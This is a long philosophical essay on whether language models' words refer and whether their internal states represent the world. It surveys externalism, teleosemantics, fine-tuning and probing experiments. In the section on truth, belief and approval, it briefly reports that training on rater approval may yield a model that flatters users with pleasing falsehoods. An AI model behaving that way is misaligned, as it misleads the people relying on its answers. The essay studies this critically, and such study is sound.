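Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain externalism with an example adapted from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Luke, a student, has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads one sentence, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He then texts a friend that Peano proved this. His message is a false claim about Peano, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. If "Peano" referred to whoever fits Luke's beliefs, it would refer to Gödel and the message would be true. Luke therefore refers to Peano without knowing anything about him.

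Kripke's explanation was that names spread from person to person. Parents name a baby and talk about him to friends, who talk about him to others. Luke's use of "Peano" belongs to a chain that leads back to Peano, and that chain does more than Luke's beliefs to determine whom he is referring to.

Hilary Putnam made a similar point about general words in 1975. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet that looks just like Earth but has a chemical called XYZ in its rivers and taps instead of H₂O. Its inhabitants speak a language that sounds like English. Before anyone knows any chemistry, people on the two planets have the same beliefs about what they call "water". Yet the word stands for H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids each community has used it for.

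Putnam also noted that many people cannot tell elms from beeches. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", they are wrong, so "beech" refers to beeches even when they use it. Putnam thought this was partly because ordinary speakers defer to experts about which trees are beeches.

### Identical models with different referents

Two copies of a network, one trained on text from Earth and the other on matching text from Twin Earth, would end up with identical weights. If models inherit reference from their training text, "water" refers to H₂O in the first copy's output and to XYZ in the second's. Inspecting a model therefore cannot by itself show what its words refer to.

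A model's output may not even show whether its words refer at all. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, an essay on nonsite.org, imagines a duplicate of a language model that arises by accident, without training on human writing. The duplicate would produce the same sentences as the original, but the essay holds that it would not be stating truths. Not everyone will share this intuition, but anyone who thinks words refer only because of their history will find it hard to avoid.

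Inspecting a model can still be relevant, because most externalist theories also require something of the speaker. Luke, for example, had to read the sentence and pick up the name. Philosophers who apply externalism to language models disagree mainly about how much the model itself has to do.

### Text with a history of use

Mandelkern and Linzen reply to the argument that a model's words cannot refer because the model has access only to form, and form does not determine reference. They accept the point about form, but argue that training text is more than form because it consists of words that people used to refer to things. The history of that use determines what "Peano" refers to in the text, even if a reader doesn't know it. Luke, for example, is wrong about this history, since he thinks the name traces back to the person who proved incompleteness.

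This removes an obstacle, but it doesn't show that a model's own words refer. If ants crawling over sand happen to trace the shape of Luke's sentence, the pattern doesn't refer to Peano, because no chain connects it to him. A model trained on the sentence Luke read might also produce "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", and the question is whether the model is more like Luke or the ants.

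Mandelkern and Linzen think that belonging to a speech community may be enough to connect a speaker's words to their referents. Models seem to converse in ordinary ways, which suggests that they are more like Luke, but Mandelkern and Linzen say they have no decisive argument. The model also differs from the ants in that it produces the name because people wrote it, not by coincidence. In an earlier version of the paper, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) note that a model trained on very diverse text might belong to many communities at once. The referents of many of its words could then be indeterminate, although they think the same is true of people to a lesser degree.

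Their final example is Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He eventually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would presumably say that he refers to Peano. If so, isolation from the world is not enough to stop a model's words from referring. But Izzy is a person who evidently wants to get out, so a critic who thinks that models lack desires and intentions can accept that Izzy refers and still deny that a model's words do.

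### The aardvark called Napoleon

Kripke thought that someone who hears a name uses it to refer to the same thing as the person they heard it from only if they intend to. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to their pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that if reference requires an intention, the requirement has to be modest. Luke intends to talk about whoever proved incompleteness, but he refers to Peano anyway, so the required intention cannot depend on his beliefs about the referent. It also cannot require explicit thought about reference, because young children use names successfully without it. At most, a speaker needs an implicit intention to go along with how the community uses the word. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have this intention.

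Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's words cannot refer merely because people's words do. They accept externalism but hold that speakers' intentions are still needed to settle which meaning a word has. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else sees that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. What she said still seems false, so her intention determines the meaning even when her listeners understand her differently. They think that if a model without intentions produced the same sentence, there would be no fact about which kind of bat the word meant.

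They extend this to every word. "Boot" means footwear in Canada and can mean the storage space of a car in Britain, so the word has no particular meaning until a speaker's intention selects a set of conventions. They think people treat a model's output as if a competent speaker had produced it, and that this gives the output only an "ersatz" meaning.

The intentions they require are modest too. Luke would have one if he had acquired a concept of Peano from what he read and that concept explained his use of the name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons why a model cannot have a similar intention. The tokens it processes often don't correspond to meaningful units. It uses the same vector for both meanings of "bat". The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so the model has no way of knowing that its vectors represent language. And it is trained only to predict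 tokens.

These reasons are less convincing than the case of Sita. "Bat", like "bank", has a single vector only when it enters the network. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study of BERT in which the vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for different senses. The point about proteins would also count against people, because neurons use much the same kind of signal for sounds as for sights. The argument from prediction is another case of the redescription fallacy.

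Shared names are a harder problem. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if a model's use of a name refers to the main source of what it has learned about that name, then a model that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score might be referring to the famous boxer. But automated messages can already refer to one of several people with the same name. The nonsite.org essay gives the example of its author, Samuel, sharing an email account with a son of the same name. A bank's automated "Message for SAMUEL" refers to one of them in particular, although nobody at the bank has either of them in mind. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* attributes this to the shared purposes of the bank and its customers, which began when each Samuel filled in a form. A model that looks up a customer's record could refer to the right Muhammad in the same way. This would still rely on people's intentions, without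 requiring the program to have any.

### Chains without intentions

Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, develops the externalist argument assuming that models have no mental states. He distinguishes learning a name from using it later. Because people use familiar names more or less automatically, he thinks later uses don't require a positive intention to refer as others do. It is enough that the speaker has not decided to use the name differently.

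Learning a name is more demanding, because something must ensure that the learner's future uses continue the earlier ones. In people, this is the intention to use the name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Koch argues that in language models it is the design, since developers build them to apply words "in just the same way" as in their training texts. Kripke required the intention in order to exclude cases like hearing the name "Napoleon" and giving it to a pet aardvark. Koch thinks a system that cannot deviate from existing use serves the same purpose without having intentions.

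However, a chatbot can use a name differently from its training data. If a user writes "My aardvark is called Napoleon. What should I feed him?", a good chatbot will use "Napoleon" for the aardvark. Koch allows that a chatbot can pick up a name and its reference from a user for the length of a conversation. But then a word like "Napoleon" can belong to a chain from the training data or to one that the user has just started, and something in the chatbot's design must determine which. The surrounding text usually makes this clear, so this is more a gap in the argument than a refutation.

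Koch extends the argument beyond names. Kripke suggested that "gold" got its reference much as names do, when people used the word for whatever substance certain samples were made of and then passed it on. Other philosophers have applied this account to any word that people can introduce by pointing to examples and using it for everything of the same type. Koch takes this account to cover "water", "tiger" and "electron", as well as social terms such as "money" and "point guard" (a position in basketball). A model that inherits the reference of "Napoleon" can inherit the reference of these words in the same way.

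Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, agrees that models' words refer but calls Koch's argument "needlessly controversial". He thinks a speaker needs at least an implicit intention to refer. If someone who kept saying "Barack Obama" told us they did not intend to refer to anyone, we would doubt that they were referring to the former president. He also denies that models use words just as people do. Models learn words as vectors, and a model without perception cannot describe a beach ball in front of it as red. These differences show that Koch overstated how similarly models and people use words, but his conclusion requires only that the words keep their reference, which they could do even if models learn and use them very differently.

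Green's own argument uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which is the act of uttering words as belonging to a certain vocabulary and grammar. Someone could perform one by saying the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" while knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. The sentence would still mean that the dog barks. Dust that happened to settle in the same shape would not form words at all. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings. The argument would cover words like "and" and "might", which Koch's argument leaves out.

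Grammar alone cannot make a model's words refer, though. A model trained on Grindrod's artificial language would also be sensitive to grammar, but its words would not refer, because the expressions in that language stand for nothing. "Mbwa" stands for dogs because Swahili speakers have used it for dogs. Green's account therefore also depends on the history of the words, even if it avoids Kripke's theory of how that history works.

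### Designers and data

The nonsite.org essay rejects Koch's claim that models join human chains of communication. Training uses internet posts only as data about sequences of words. A researcher could count how often "and" occurs in books by Kant and Ayer, and the count would be the same whether or not either philosopher meant anything. According to *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a model's relation to its training text is similar.

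The analogy is not very close, because the count produces a number, while a model produces words. A better comparison might be a computer program that compiles a book's index by matching strings of letters. The program does not use the words' meanings, but "Kant" in the index still refers to Kant. The essay also relies on ChatGPT's account of how it works. In an appendix, ChatGPT attributes the accuracy of that account to published documentation rather than introspection, so the account is not independent evidence.

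The essay compares a model to a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F". The thermostat has no intentions, but its makers designed it to display truths, and it does so when it works. According to the essay, models' words refer for the same kind of reason, although people must also have written the training text intentionally.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, raise a problem for views like this. Suppose one team builds a model to measure the probabilities of sentences, and another builds the same model as a chatbot. It seems odd that only the chatbot's text would be meaningful. A defender of the essay could say that both teams at least built a model of language people already used, but then the meaning would come mostly from those people.

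### A library that can write

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written without adding new ideas. Lederman and Mahowald ask whether this comparison can explain how models produce meaningful sentences that nobody has written before.

They distinguish basic from derivative reference. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word has basic reference. In a photocopy of the page, it has derivative reference, even if the page blew into a faulty photocopier and was copied by accident. If a machine copied single words at random from a large body of text, "Shakespeare" in its output would refer to the poet, as it does in a photocopy. But if the machine happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because the machine copies individual words without copying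 whatever combines them into a sentence.

A slightly better machine replaces the name in an existing sentence. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but meaningful, because the machine has preserved the sentence's structure. But replacing words can also yield grammatical nonsense, so Lederman and Mahowald suggest that models have to preserve intelligibility. Language models seem to pass their rough test, which is whether a model would produce intelligible text after training on intelligible text, and gibberish after training on gibberish.

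Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistics. They imagine training a model on English*, a language with English syntax but very different meanings. If the statistics were the same, the model would have the same weights and output. But speakers of English* would find both the training text and the output intelligible, so the example changes only meaning and doesn't show that intelligibility makes no difference. A photocopier also responds to ink, not meaning, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are usually meaningful.

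### Marion Starlight

The library comparison works less well for new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for them and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Maximilien Robespierre, but probably nobody had ever used it for him, so the model cannot have copied the name's reference from the training text.

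In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, invents names for its parts and uses those names to describe the picture. Here the parts are new as well as their names. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to manage this but did not establish how reliably they could. A model does something similar whenever it writes a program, names a function in it and then explains what the function does.

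If these names refer only derivatively, some person's intentions must be responsible. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates.

| Whose intentions | Their objection |
|---|---|
| People who rated the model's answers in training | A model without this training could probably do the task well enough for its names to refer too |
| The model's creators | Two teams could build the same model for different purposes |
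| The user who wrote the prompt | A random process could produce the same prompt by chance |
| The reader | Marks made by the wind can be just as readable as writing but mean nothing |

Lederman and Mahowald consider the reader the most promising of the four. But it would be simpler to say that the model itself intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, and this would also predict its answers to further questions. According to interpretationism, a theory associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should treat new names as some evidence that models have intentions.

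Alternatively, the model might have introduced the name "Marion Starlight" by description, as Kripke allowed people to do, using words that already referred derivatively. But some of the description, including the committee and the execution, also fits Robespierre's ally Louis de Saint-Just, so it may not be enough to explain why the name would stand for Robespierre in particular. One could test whether the model had settled on Robespierre when it used the name by returning to the same point in the conversation many times and asking who Marion Starlight is. If the model always answered "Robespierre", it would be more plausible that it had. If it sometimes answered "Saint-Just", there might be no fact about whom the name stood for.

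A consistent answer would also matter for the dispute about intentions, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only an implicit state that explains how the word is used. A stable choice of Robespierre would be a good candidate for such a state.

### Consumers of names and copies of words

Grindrod looks for theories of linguistic meaning that could apply to models without requiring intentions. He doubts that learning to predict words gives a model's internal states the kind of meaning thoughts have. But he thinks words are different, because their users can rely on a language that already exists.

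The first theory is adapted from Gareth Evans, who held that each name has a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the thing named. Producers can recognise the thing and add information from their own dealings with it, while consumers only take up information already in circulation. John's sister is a producer for "John", and someone who has only read her letters is a consumer. Everyone alive today is a consumer for "Aristotle", but consumers still use names in the full sense.

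Grindrod argues that models are consumers. They evidently store the information that goes with many names, because they can answer questions about the names' bearers and rephrase or expand their answers when asked. He thinks models, unlike people, are only ever consumers, which is most plausible for models trained only on text. A model with a camera in John's house might learn to recognise him and become a producer.

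Evans required a speaker to intend to take part in a particular naming practice, partly because different people can share a name. Grindrod drops this requirement. He mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events, such as the rest of a conversation, can settle what an earlier word referred to.

The other theory, Ruth Millikan's, explains a word's meaning by what the word does for speakers and hearers. People keep reproducing words because both benefit. A statement's function, for example, is to give the hearer a true belief, and it does so by corresponding to a state of affairs, much as a bee's dance corresponds to the location of nectar. Each new use inherits its function from earlier uses, whatever is going on in the speaker's mind.

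For a model's words to belong to this line of descent, their function must help explain why the model produces them. Function plays no part in explaining the ants' pattern. Grindrod also excludes a simple program that chooses each word based on the previous one, because its analysis of the text is too shallow to capture why people used the words. He thinks large language models do capture this, at least partly. His argument therefore depends on what models learn, which a purely historical theory could ignore.

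Neither theory settles what a model refers to with a word like "that". People often make clear what they are referring to by pointing or relying on what everyone present can see, and Grindrod acknowledges that models have little or no access to such cues.

### Having reference without tracking anything

These views require very different things of the model.

| View | Source of reference | What the model must do |
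|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | A speech community's history of using the word | Belong to the community, perhaps with an implicit intention to conform |
| Koch | A chain of communication | Continue the use found in its training text |
| Green | The conventions of the language | Produce words in a way that is sensitive to grammar |
| *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* | Designers' intentions and people's writing | Work as its designers intended |
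| Lederman and Mahowald, on copied words | The original human text | Copy the words and, for whole sentences, preserve intelligibility |
| Grindrod, following Evans | A public naming practice | Store the information associated with the name |
| Grindrod, following Millikan | The function for which people reproduce the word | Produce the word partly because of that function |

If any of these views is right, the sceptic is wrong to say that a model's words are related only to other words. "Peano" in the model's output refers to Peano, and the sentence "Peano proved incompleteness" is false because Peano did not prove it. In this sense of "access", the model's isolation from the world is no more of an obstacle than Izzy's.

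But the original claim was that a model cannot be *sensitive* to such relations, and a sceptic can maintain this while accepting that its words refer. Lederman and Mahowald describe a machine that copies words at random. When it produces "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, yet the machine is not sensitive to anything about him. Reference obtained by copying is therefore no evidence of tracking. A failure to track also doesn't show that a word does not refer, since Luke refers to Peano even though he cannot tell him from Gödel.

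Grindrod's versions of Evans's and Millikan's accounts narrow the gap, because they require the model to have learned something about the names or why people use the words. Whether it has learned this depends on its internal states, so we cannot find out from the history of its training text.

Externalism offers even less support for the idea that models recognise reference. Its defenders argue that speakers can refer without thinking about reference. If models' words refer for the same reason, the fact that they refer is no reason to think that models represent words as standing for things.

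## Whether training gives internal states the function of tracking the world

A word can refer to something because earlier speakers used it that way, but an internal state of a language model has no earlier users. If a state is about cats, rather than merely occurring with the word "cat", something else must explain why it is about cats and how it could be wrong. The most developed proposal is teleosemantics, the view that a state represents the things that selection gave it the function of carrying information about.

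### The frog and the speck

A frog shoots out its tongue when something small and dark moves across its view. The thing is usually a fly but sometimes a speck of dirt. It seems natural to say the frog's brain misrepresented the speck as a fly, but the causes of the brain state don't justify this. Flies and specks both produce the state, so judged by its causes alone, it might mean "fly or speck" and never be wrong.

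Teleosemantics appeals to history instead. The state helped the frog's ancestors survive because it directed their tongues to flies, while specks did them no good. It therefore has the function of indicating flies, much as a heart has the function of pumping blood and not of making a noise. A thing can fail to perform its function, which makes misrepresentation possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, defenders of these theories usually identify a thing's function with what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. If learning is similar enough to natural selection, the theory can apply to a neural network.

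Hearts have a function but don't represent anything, so having a function is not enough to make something a representation. As Grindrod explains, Ruth Millikan also requires that the state perform its function by corresponding to some state of affairs.

The frog also illustrates a long-standing problem for the theory. If nearly every small dark moving thing in the ancestral pond was a fly, the rule "snap at small dark moving things" worked as well there as "snap at flies". Philosophers disagree about whether the frog's internal state represents flies or small dark moving things. A similar problem arises for language models, because what people write and what is true mostly coincide.

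### The vector grounding problem

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (first released in 2023 and published in a journal in February 2026), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply teleosemantics to language models. They ask whether a model's vectors can be about things outside language, regardless of how human readers interpret them, and distinguish five kinds of grounding.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
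|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world | "Cat" and cats |
| Sensorimotor | A word and representations from perception or movement | "Cat" and a visual memory of a cat |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Cat" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' uses of a word | Agreeing whether "cat" includes lions |
| Epistemic | A word and stored information | "Cat" and a database entry on cats |

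They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. The other four kinds of grounding connect representations to other representations, and it remains unclear how any of these connects to the world. For instance, if the word "cat" is grounded in a visual memory, that memory must itself be a memory of cats. Words like "and" may be an exception, since their meaning may consist entirely of the inferences they allow.

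For referential grounding, an internal state must carry information about a thing, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. The state must also have been selected for carrying that information. In a 2026 summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that carrying the information must have helped the system persist or reproduce. Without the selection requirement, every effect would represent its cause, and no representation could be mistaken.

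They think a model trained only on text can meet the first condition indirectly. John's sister sees his cats and writes about them, so her letters carry information about the cats. The model gets this information second-hand, but most people's knowledge of enriched uranium is second-hand too. The remaining difference, which Grindrod also notes, is that people can perceive some things directly, while such a model learns everything through other people's words.

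Their main argument that the second condition is met appeals to fine-tuning. Raters compare a chatbot's answers, partly for accuracy, and training then strengthens whatever in the network led to the better ones. If an internal state persists through training because it helps the model answer questions about Paris correctly, its success depended on what Paris is like, not only on which words usually follow "Paris". When the state leads to a false answer, it fails by a standard outside the text, as the frog fails when it catches a speck.

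The 2023 version also considered how a model might acquire such a function without fine-tuning. It distinguished the "proximate" function of predicting the next token from "ultimate" functions that the model might serve by predicting tokens. A prompt containing examples might give the model an ultimate function. If a user pairs several colour names with numerical colour codes and asks for the code for "cyan", the examples set a standard that the answer can fail to meet. This function would last only as long as the task. More speculatively, a model that learns to predict moves in a game might acquire the function of tracking the board, because this is the best way to predict the moves.

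The 2026 summary also relies mainly on fine-tuning. Coelho Mollo and Millière say there, "more tentatively", that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough, most plausibly in domains with formal rules. They reason that prediction can favour states that track whatever structure generated the data. Their position has changed little, and they do not argue in either version that next-word training generally gives a model's states the function of tracking the world.

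Their account also implies that a model doesn't need a camera or a robot body for referential grounding, and that having one isn't enough. The 2023 version denied referential grounding to CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match pictures with captions, because this training sets no standard beyond the pictures and captions. This seems too strict, because a photograph of a cat depends on the cat at least as closely as a rater's opinion does, and it is hard to see why only the opinion could supply a standard that involves cats. The argument is more convincing for a robot that carries out a language model's commands without changing the model. Whether the robot picks up the right apple has no effect on the model's states, so it cannot explain why they persist. The 2026 summary treats newer robot models differently because their training depends on whether their actions succeed.

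### Whether prediction is only about words

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that language models could not represent the concrete objects people talk about, because predicting text is a task within language. He was more optimistic about chatbots, which may perform tasks that concern the rest of the world. (Grindrod reports that Butlin has since modified his position.)

In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory reaches a similar result for a simple system that represents words as vectors, called embeddings. The system uses the Word2Vec algorithm, according to Umeå University's notice of Mallory's talk of the same title. Word2Vec learns one fixed vector for each word by predicting which words occur together. Mallory uses a version of teleosemantics in which a representation's content depends on the process that uses it, and concludes that the vectors describe facts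 about the contexts in which words appear. They are also what Millikan called "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which both describe something and direct a response to it, as a bee's dance does.

On this account, the vector for "cat" is about where the word "cat" occurs in text. But Word2Vec gives "cat" the same vector in every story, so it has no state that could track how many cats John has as a story unfolds. A modern language model might have such a state, so Mallory's conclusion about fixed vectors does not necessarily apply to it.

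Grindrod's first objection to Coelho Mollo and Millière rests on his example of a model trained on an artificial language whose expressions stand for nothing. That model could still predict the next word well, so he concludes that next-word prediction is not the kind of learning that gives internal states a function involving the world.

The example shows that success at prediction doesn't guarantee such a function. It leaves open whether prediction sometimes produces one, because the same training task can select for different things in different data. Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal leave descendants, which is not specifically about flies, just as predicting tokens is not specifically about cats. A frog's internal state can have the function of indicating flies because of the environment in which frogs evolved. A lineage that never encountered flies would have had no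 state with that function, but this doesn't show that actual frogs lack one.

Teleosemantics needs a principle for deciding which link in a causal chain a state represents. A defender of Grindrod could argue that frogs differ from language models because the frog's ancestors had to catch real flies, which fed them, whereas a model's training would have gone exactly the same way if people had written the same texts and cats had never existed. But the frog's ancestors would also have done just as well on specks that were as nourishing as flies. In both cases, something nearer the reward (the nourishment or the text) could have had the same effect without its usual cause (flies or cats).

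A state may have the function of tracking whatever explains why it was useful. Suppose John's sister mentions his cats, a neighbour writes to complain about them and a vet bills him for three vaccinations. The neighbour's letter helps to predict the number on the bill because both depend on John's cats. A state that combined evidence from these three writers to predict a fourth writer's text would be useful because all four were responding to the same cats. In Grindrod's artificial language, one passage might help to predict another, but never because both were about the same animals.

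The writers' beliefs are also part of this explanation. If everyone who wrote about John shared the same mistake, a model could predict their writing well by tracking the mistake. The case that a model tracks cats is therefore strongest when many writers have independent evidence and don't all make the same errors.

### Whether fine-tuning is too marginal

Grindrod's second objection is that fine-tuning is a "relatively marginal" procedure. Pretraining produced the abilities that made people ask whether models mean anything, so it would be odd if a small adjustment afterwards gave models meaningful states. As evidence, he notes that the pretrained GPT-3 outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on a range of tasks.

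This was a fair description of the models Grindrod discussed, but developers came to rely much more on reinforcement learning in 2025. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, and training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded ones. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported applying it directly to a pretrained model, with rewards based mainly on whether final answers were correct. The model's accuracy on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported using more than 10% as much computing to post-train its V3.2 model as to pretrain it. Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 summary also describes fine-tuning as increasingly central to what models can do, although it gives no figures.

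DeepSeek's numbers cover only one company, and a tenth of the computing is still a small share. But post-training now clearly has more than a marginal effect on what models can do. The objection still applies to fluent writing about ordinary subjects, the ability that first impressed people, because models already had it before fine-tuning.

The amount of training may not matter, because teleosemantics requires selection for carrying information, and even brief training could select for this. It matters more whether the training acted on the state in question. A state that formed in pretraining might survive fine-tuning because it helped the model give accurate answers, or only because nothing disturbed it. The state would satisfy Coelho Mollo and Millière's condition only in the first case.

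The function a state acquires also depends on what earned the reward. Much of the new training uses problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. If a program has to run and pass a test, the reward depends on what the program does, and not just on what people say about it. This is a good reason to think that the relevant states acquire the function of tracking the behaviour of programs, but such rewards don't give a state the function of tracking cats.

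### Truth, belief and approval

For most other subjects, people, or models trained on people's judgments, decide which answers to reward. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that pretrained states represent statistics about which words occur together, while fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. If a rater thinks John has two cats when he has three, training will reward the answer "two".

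How serious this is depends on how the raters work. If a rater counts John's cats before rating an answer, the reward depends on the cats, but if the rater relies on memory, it depends only on the rater's belief. Connecting to the world through a person is not a problem in itself, since according to Coelho Mollo and Millière, people also learn much of what they know from others.

Raters may also reward something other than accuracy. Reynolds (2026) points out in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that a system can track raters' approval very accurately while its statements become less true. If raters like confident answers that agree with them, training may produce a model that flatters its users. On a teleosemantic view, some of this model's states might then have the function of indicating what people want to hear, and a flattering falsehood would be a success by that standard.

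Reynolds's main point is that having content is different from being able to correct one's errors. His paper accepts, for the sake of argument, that a model's states may refer to things. It then asks whether a new discrepancy between an answer and the world can change what the system produces. Reynolds calls this ability "corrective control" and breaks it down into five requirements:

- information about the relevant fact must reach the system;
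- the system must be able to register a discrepancy;
- the check must not simply repeat the error that produced the answer;
- the discrepancy must be specific enough to guide a response;
- the response must be able to improve the answer in time.

A thermometer could have a separate, accurate monitor that raises an alarm whenever the thermometer drifts. If everyone ignores the alarm, the first four requirements are met, but nothing corrects the reading.

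Training against a computer's checks can meet all five while it lasts. Once the weights are fixed, the model keeps the benefit of past corrections but cannot receive new ones from that source. Reynolds calls this inherited benefit "derivative" answerability, as opposed to "live" answerability. If John adopts a fourth cat after training ends, a model with no new information will still give the number as three. A tool that looked up his current household could correct the answer. Taking the most common of ten answers from the model probably would not, because all ten would rely on the same outdated information.

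This does not count against the claim that the model's states have the function of tracking the world. A frog that keeps snapping at specks is bad at correcting itself, but it is making an error only because its brain state has the function of indicating something other than specks. The ability to correct errors also does not require the original state to have that kind of function, since a separate checker might do the correcting.

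### When the text is mostly accurate

If everything in a corpus were true, training on it would reward a state equally for tracking the truth and for tracking what people write. If the corpus contains errors, training can reward one more than the other. Suppose a model has to predict whether texts affirm or deny each of many claims, half of which are true, and the texts are correct on 95% of them. The table shows the lowest average prediction error, in bits, the model could achieve with different information, assuming that all texts make the same mistakes.

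| What the model's state carries | Average error per claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 1 bit |
| Whether the claim is true | 0.29 bits |
| What the texts say about the claim | 0 bits |

The middle figure is the uncertainty left by a 5% chance of error, −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits. Tracking the truth would therefore achieve about 71% of the possible improvement, and tracking the shared mistakes as well would achieve all of it. Training on mostly accurate text pushes a model strongly towards tracking the truth, and less strongly towards departing from it where people are predictably wrong.

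If the mistakes are scattered at random among writers, there is no shared error to learn, and the best prediction for the next writer is the true answer, with a 5% chance of a mistake. The widespread view is then also the true one, so the old dispute about flies and small dark things arises again.

Researchers could separate some of these possibilities by planting shared mistakes in a training corpus. They could invent several thousand households and write letters, vet bills and shopping lists for them. For some households, every letter would give the wrong number of cats, while the bills and lists implied the right one. After training a small model from scratch on these documents, the researchers could look for internal states that carry each number and alter them to see which predictions change. If the model used a state carrying the right number to predict new kinds of document about the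 household, that would be evidence that training had favoured tracking the household and not just repeating the letters. A sceptic could still reply that the state was useful only for predicting text. No experiment of this kind can remove that objection entirely, because in pretraining the world can affect a model's success only through text.

Rewards can depend on the world more directly. Researchers could make three copies of a pretrained model and reward one for true answers, another for answers that raters believe, and the third at random. Many of the questions would have to be ones that the raters are known to get wrong. At intervals during training, the researchers would disable a candidate state and measure how much reward each copy lost. If the state became more important in the first copy and less important in the second, its contribution to true answers would be a good explanation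 of why it persisted in the first. If its importance stayed the same in all three, the state had probably just survived from pretraining.

Inspecting a finished model cannot replace these comparisons, because the same state could have persisted for different reasons. Some philosophers take this as a reason to seek a theory that depends less on history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues for an alternative to functions derived from a system's causal past. In their 2026 summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow that the best theory for artificial networks may differ from the one for animals, and that the contents of a model's states may not match any human concept. If what a state represents depends only on what it carries information about now and how the model uses it, we can learn much more from experiments on finished models.

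## Internal representations of situations and of the world

Researchers experiment on trained models to find out what information their internal states carry and whether the models use it. They have looked for representations of the contents of beakers, the discs on a game board, the forces on planets, the locations of cities and the similarities between colours. The models in these studies never saw these things, so whatever they learned about them came from sequences of symbols.

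### What a probe can establish

Suppose a researcher has a thousand stories about John's kittens and knows how many he has at the end of each. The researcher runs a model on every story and records its activations, the numbers in one of its vectors, at the last word. A probe learns from 800 of the stories to predict the number of kittens from the activations, and the other 200 serve as a test. A linear probe predicts with a weighted sum,

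prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b,

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the activations and training sets the weights w₁, w₂ and so on, along with the constant b. A nonlinear probe is a small network of its own and can compute more complicated things.

If the probe does well on the test stories, the activations carry information about the kittens. This alone shows little, because the text of the story carries the same information, and a powerful enough probe could do the counting itself. Researchers therefore train the same probe on a network with random weights and see how much worse it does. They also use control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, where they train the probe again on arbitrary labels. If it learns these almost as well as the real ones, it is probably succeeding through its own capacity to memorise.

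Neither check shows that the model *uses* the information, so researchers also alter the activations. The simplest change is to add a vector,

x′ = x + αv,

where v is the direction that the probe associates with, say, three kittens, and α sets the size of the push. If the model then continues the story as though John had three kittens, and changes little else, it was probably relying on that direction.

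The label "three kittens" still comes from the researcher. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, treat a readout supplied by an investigator as part of the measuring instrument rather than the system. An intervention is better evidence than a probe on this point because its effects pass through the model's own later layers, which operate independently of the probe.

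### Beakers, chests and keys

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) applied these methods to changing situations. Some of the texts were instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers, and others came from a text game with rooms and objects. If a chest in the game holds only a key and the player picks up the key, the chest becomes empty, although the text doesn't state this.

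They took two models already trained on ordinary text, BART and T5, and trained them further on the instructions and games. A linear probe then labelled claims such as "the chest is empty" as true, false or unknown. The table gives the percentage of objects (or pairs of objects, in the games) for which the probe got every claim right.

| Source of the prediction | Beakers | Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| T5, with both kinds of training | 75.5% | 96.9% |
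| T5, ordinary text only | 74.1% | 94.3% |
| Best model without ordinary text | 62.8% | 81.2% |
| Best model with random weights | 64.9% | 74.5% |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 74.1% |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4% | 81.8% |

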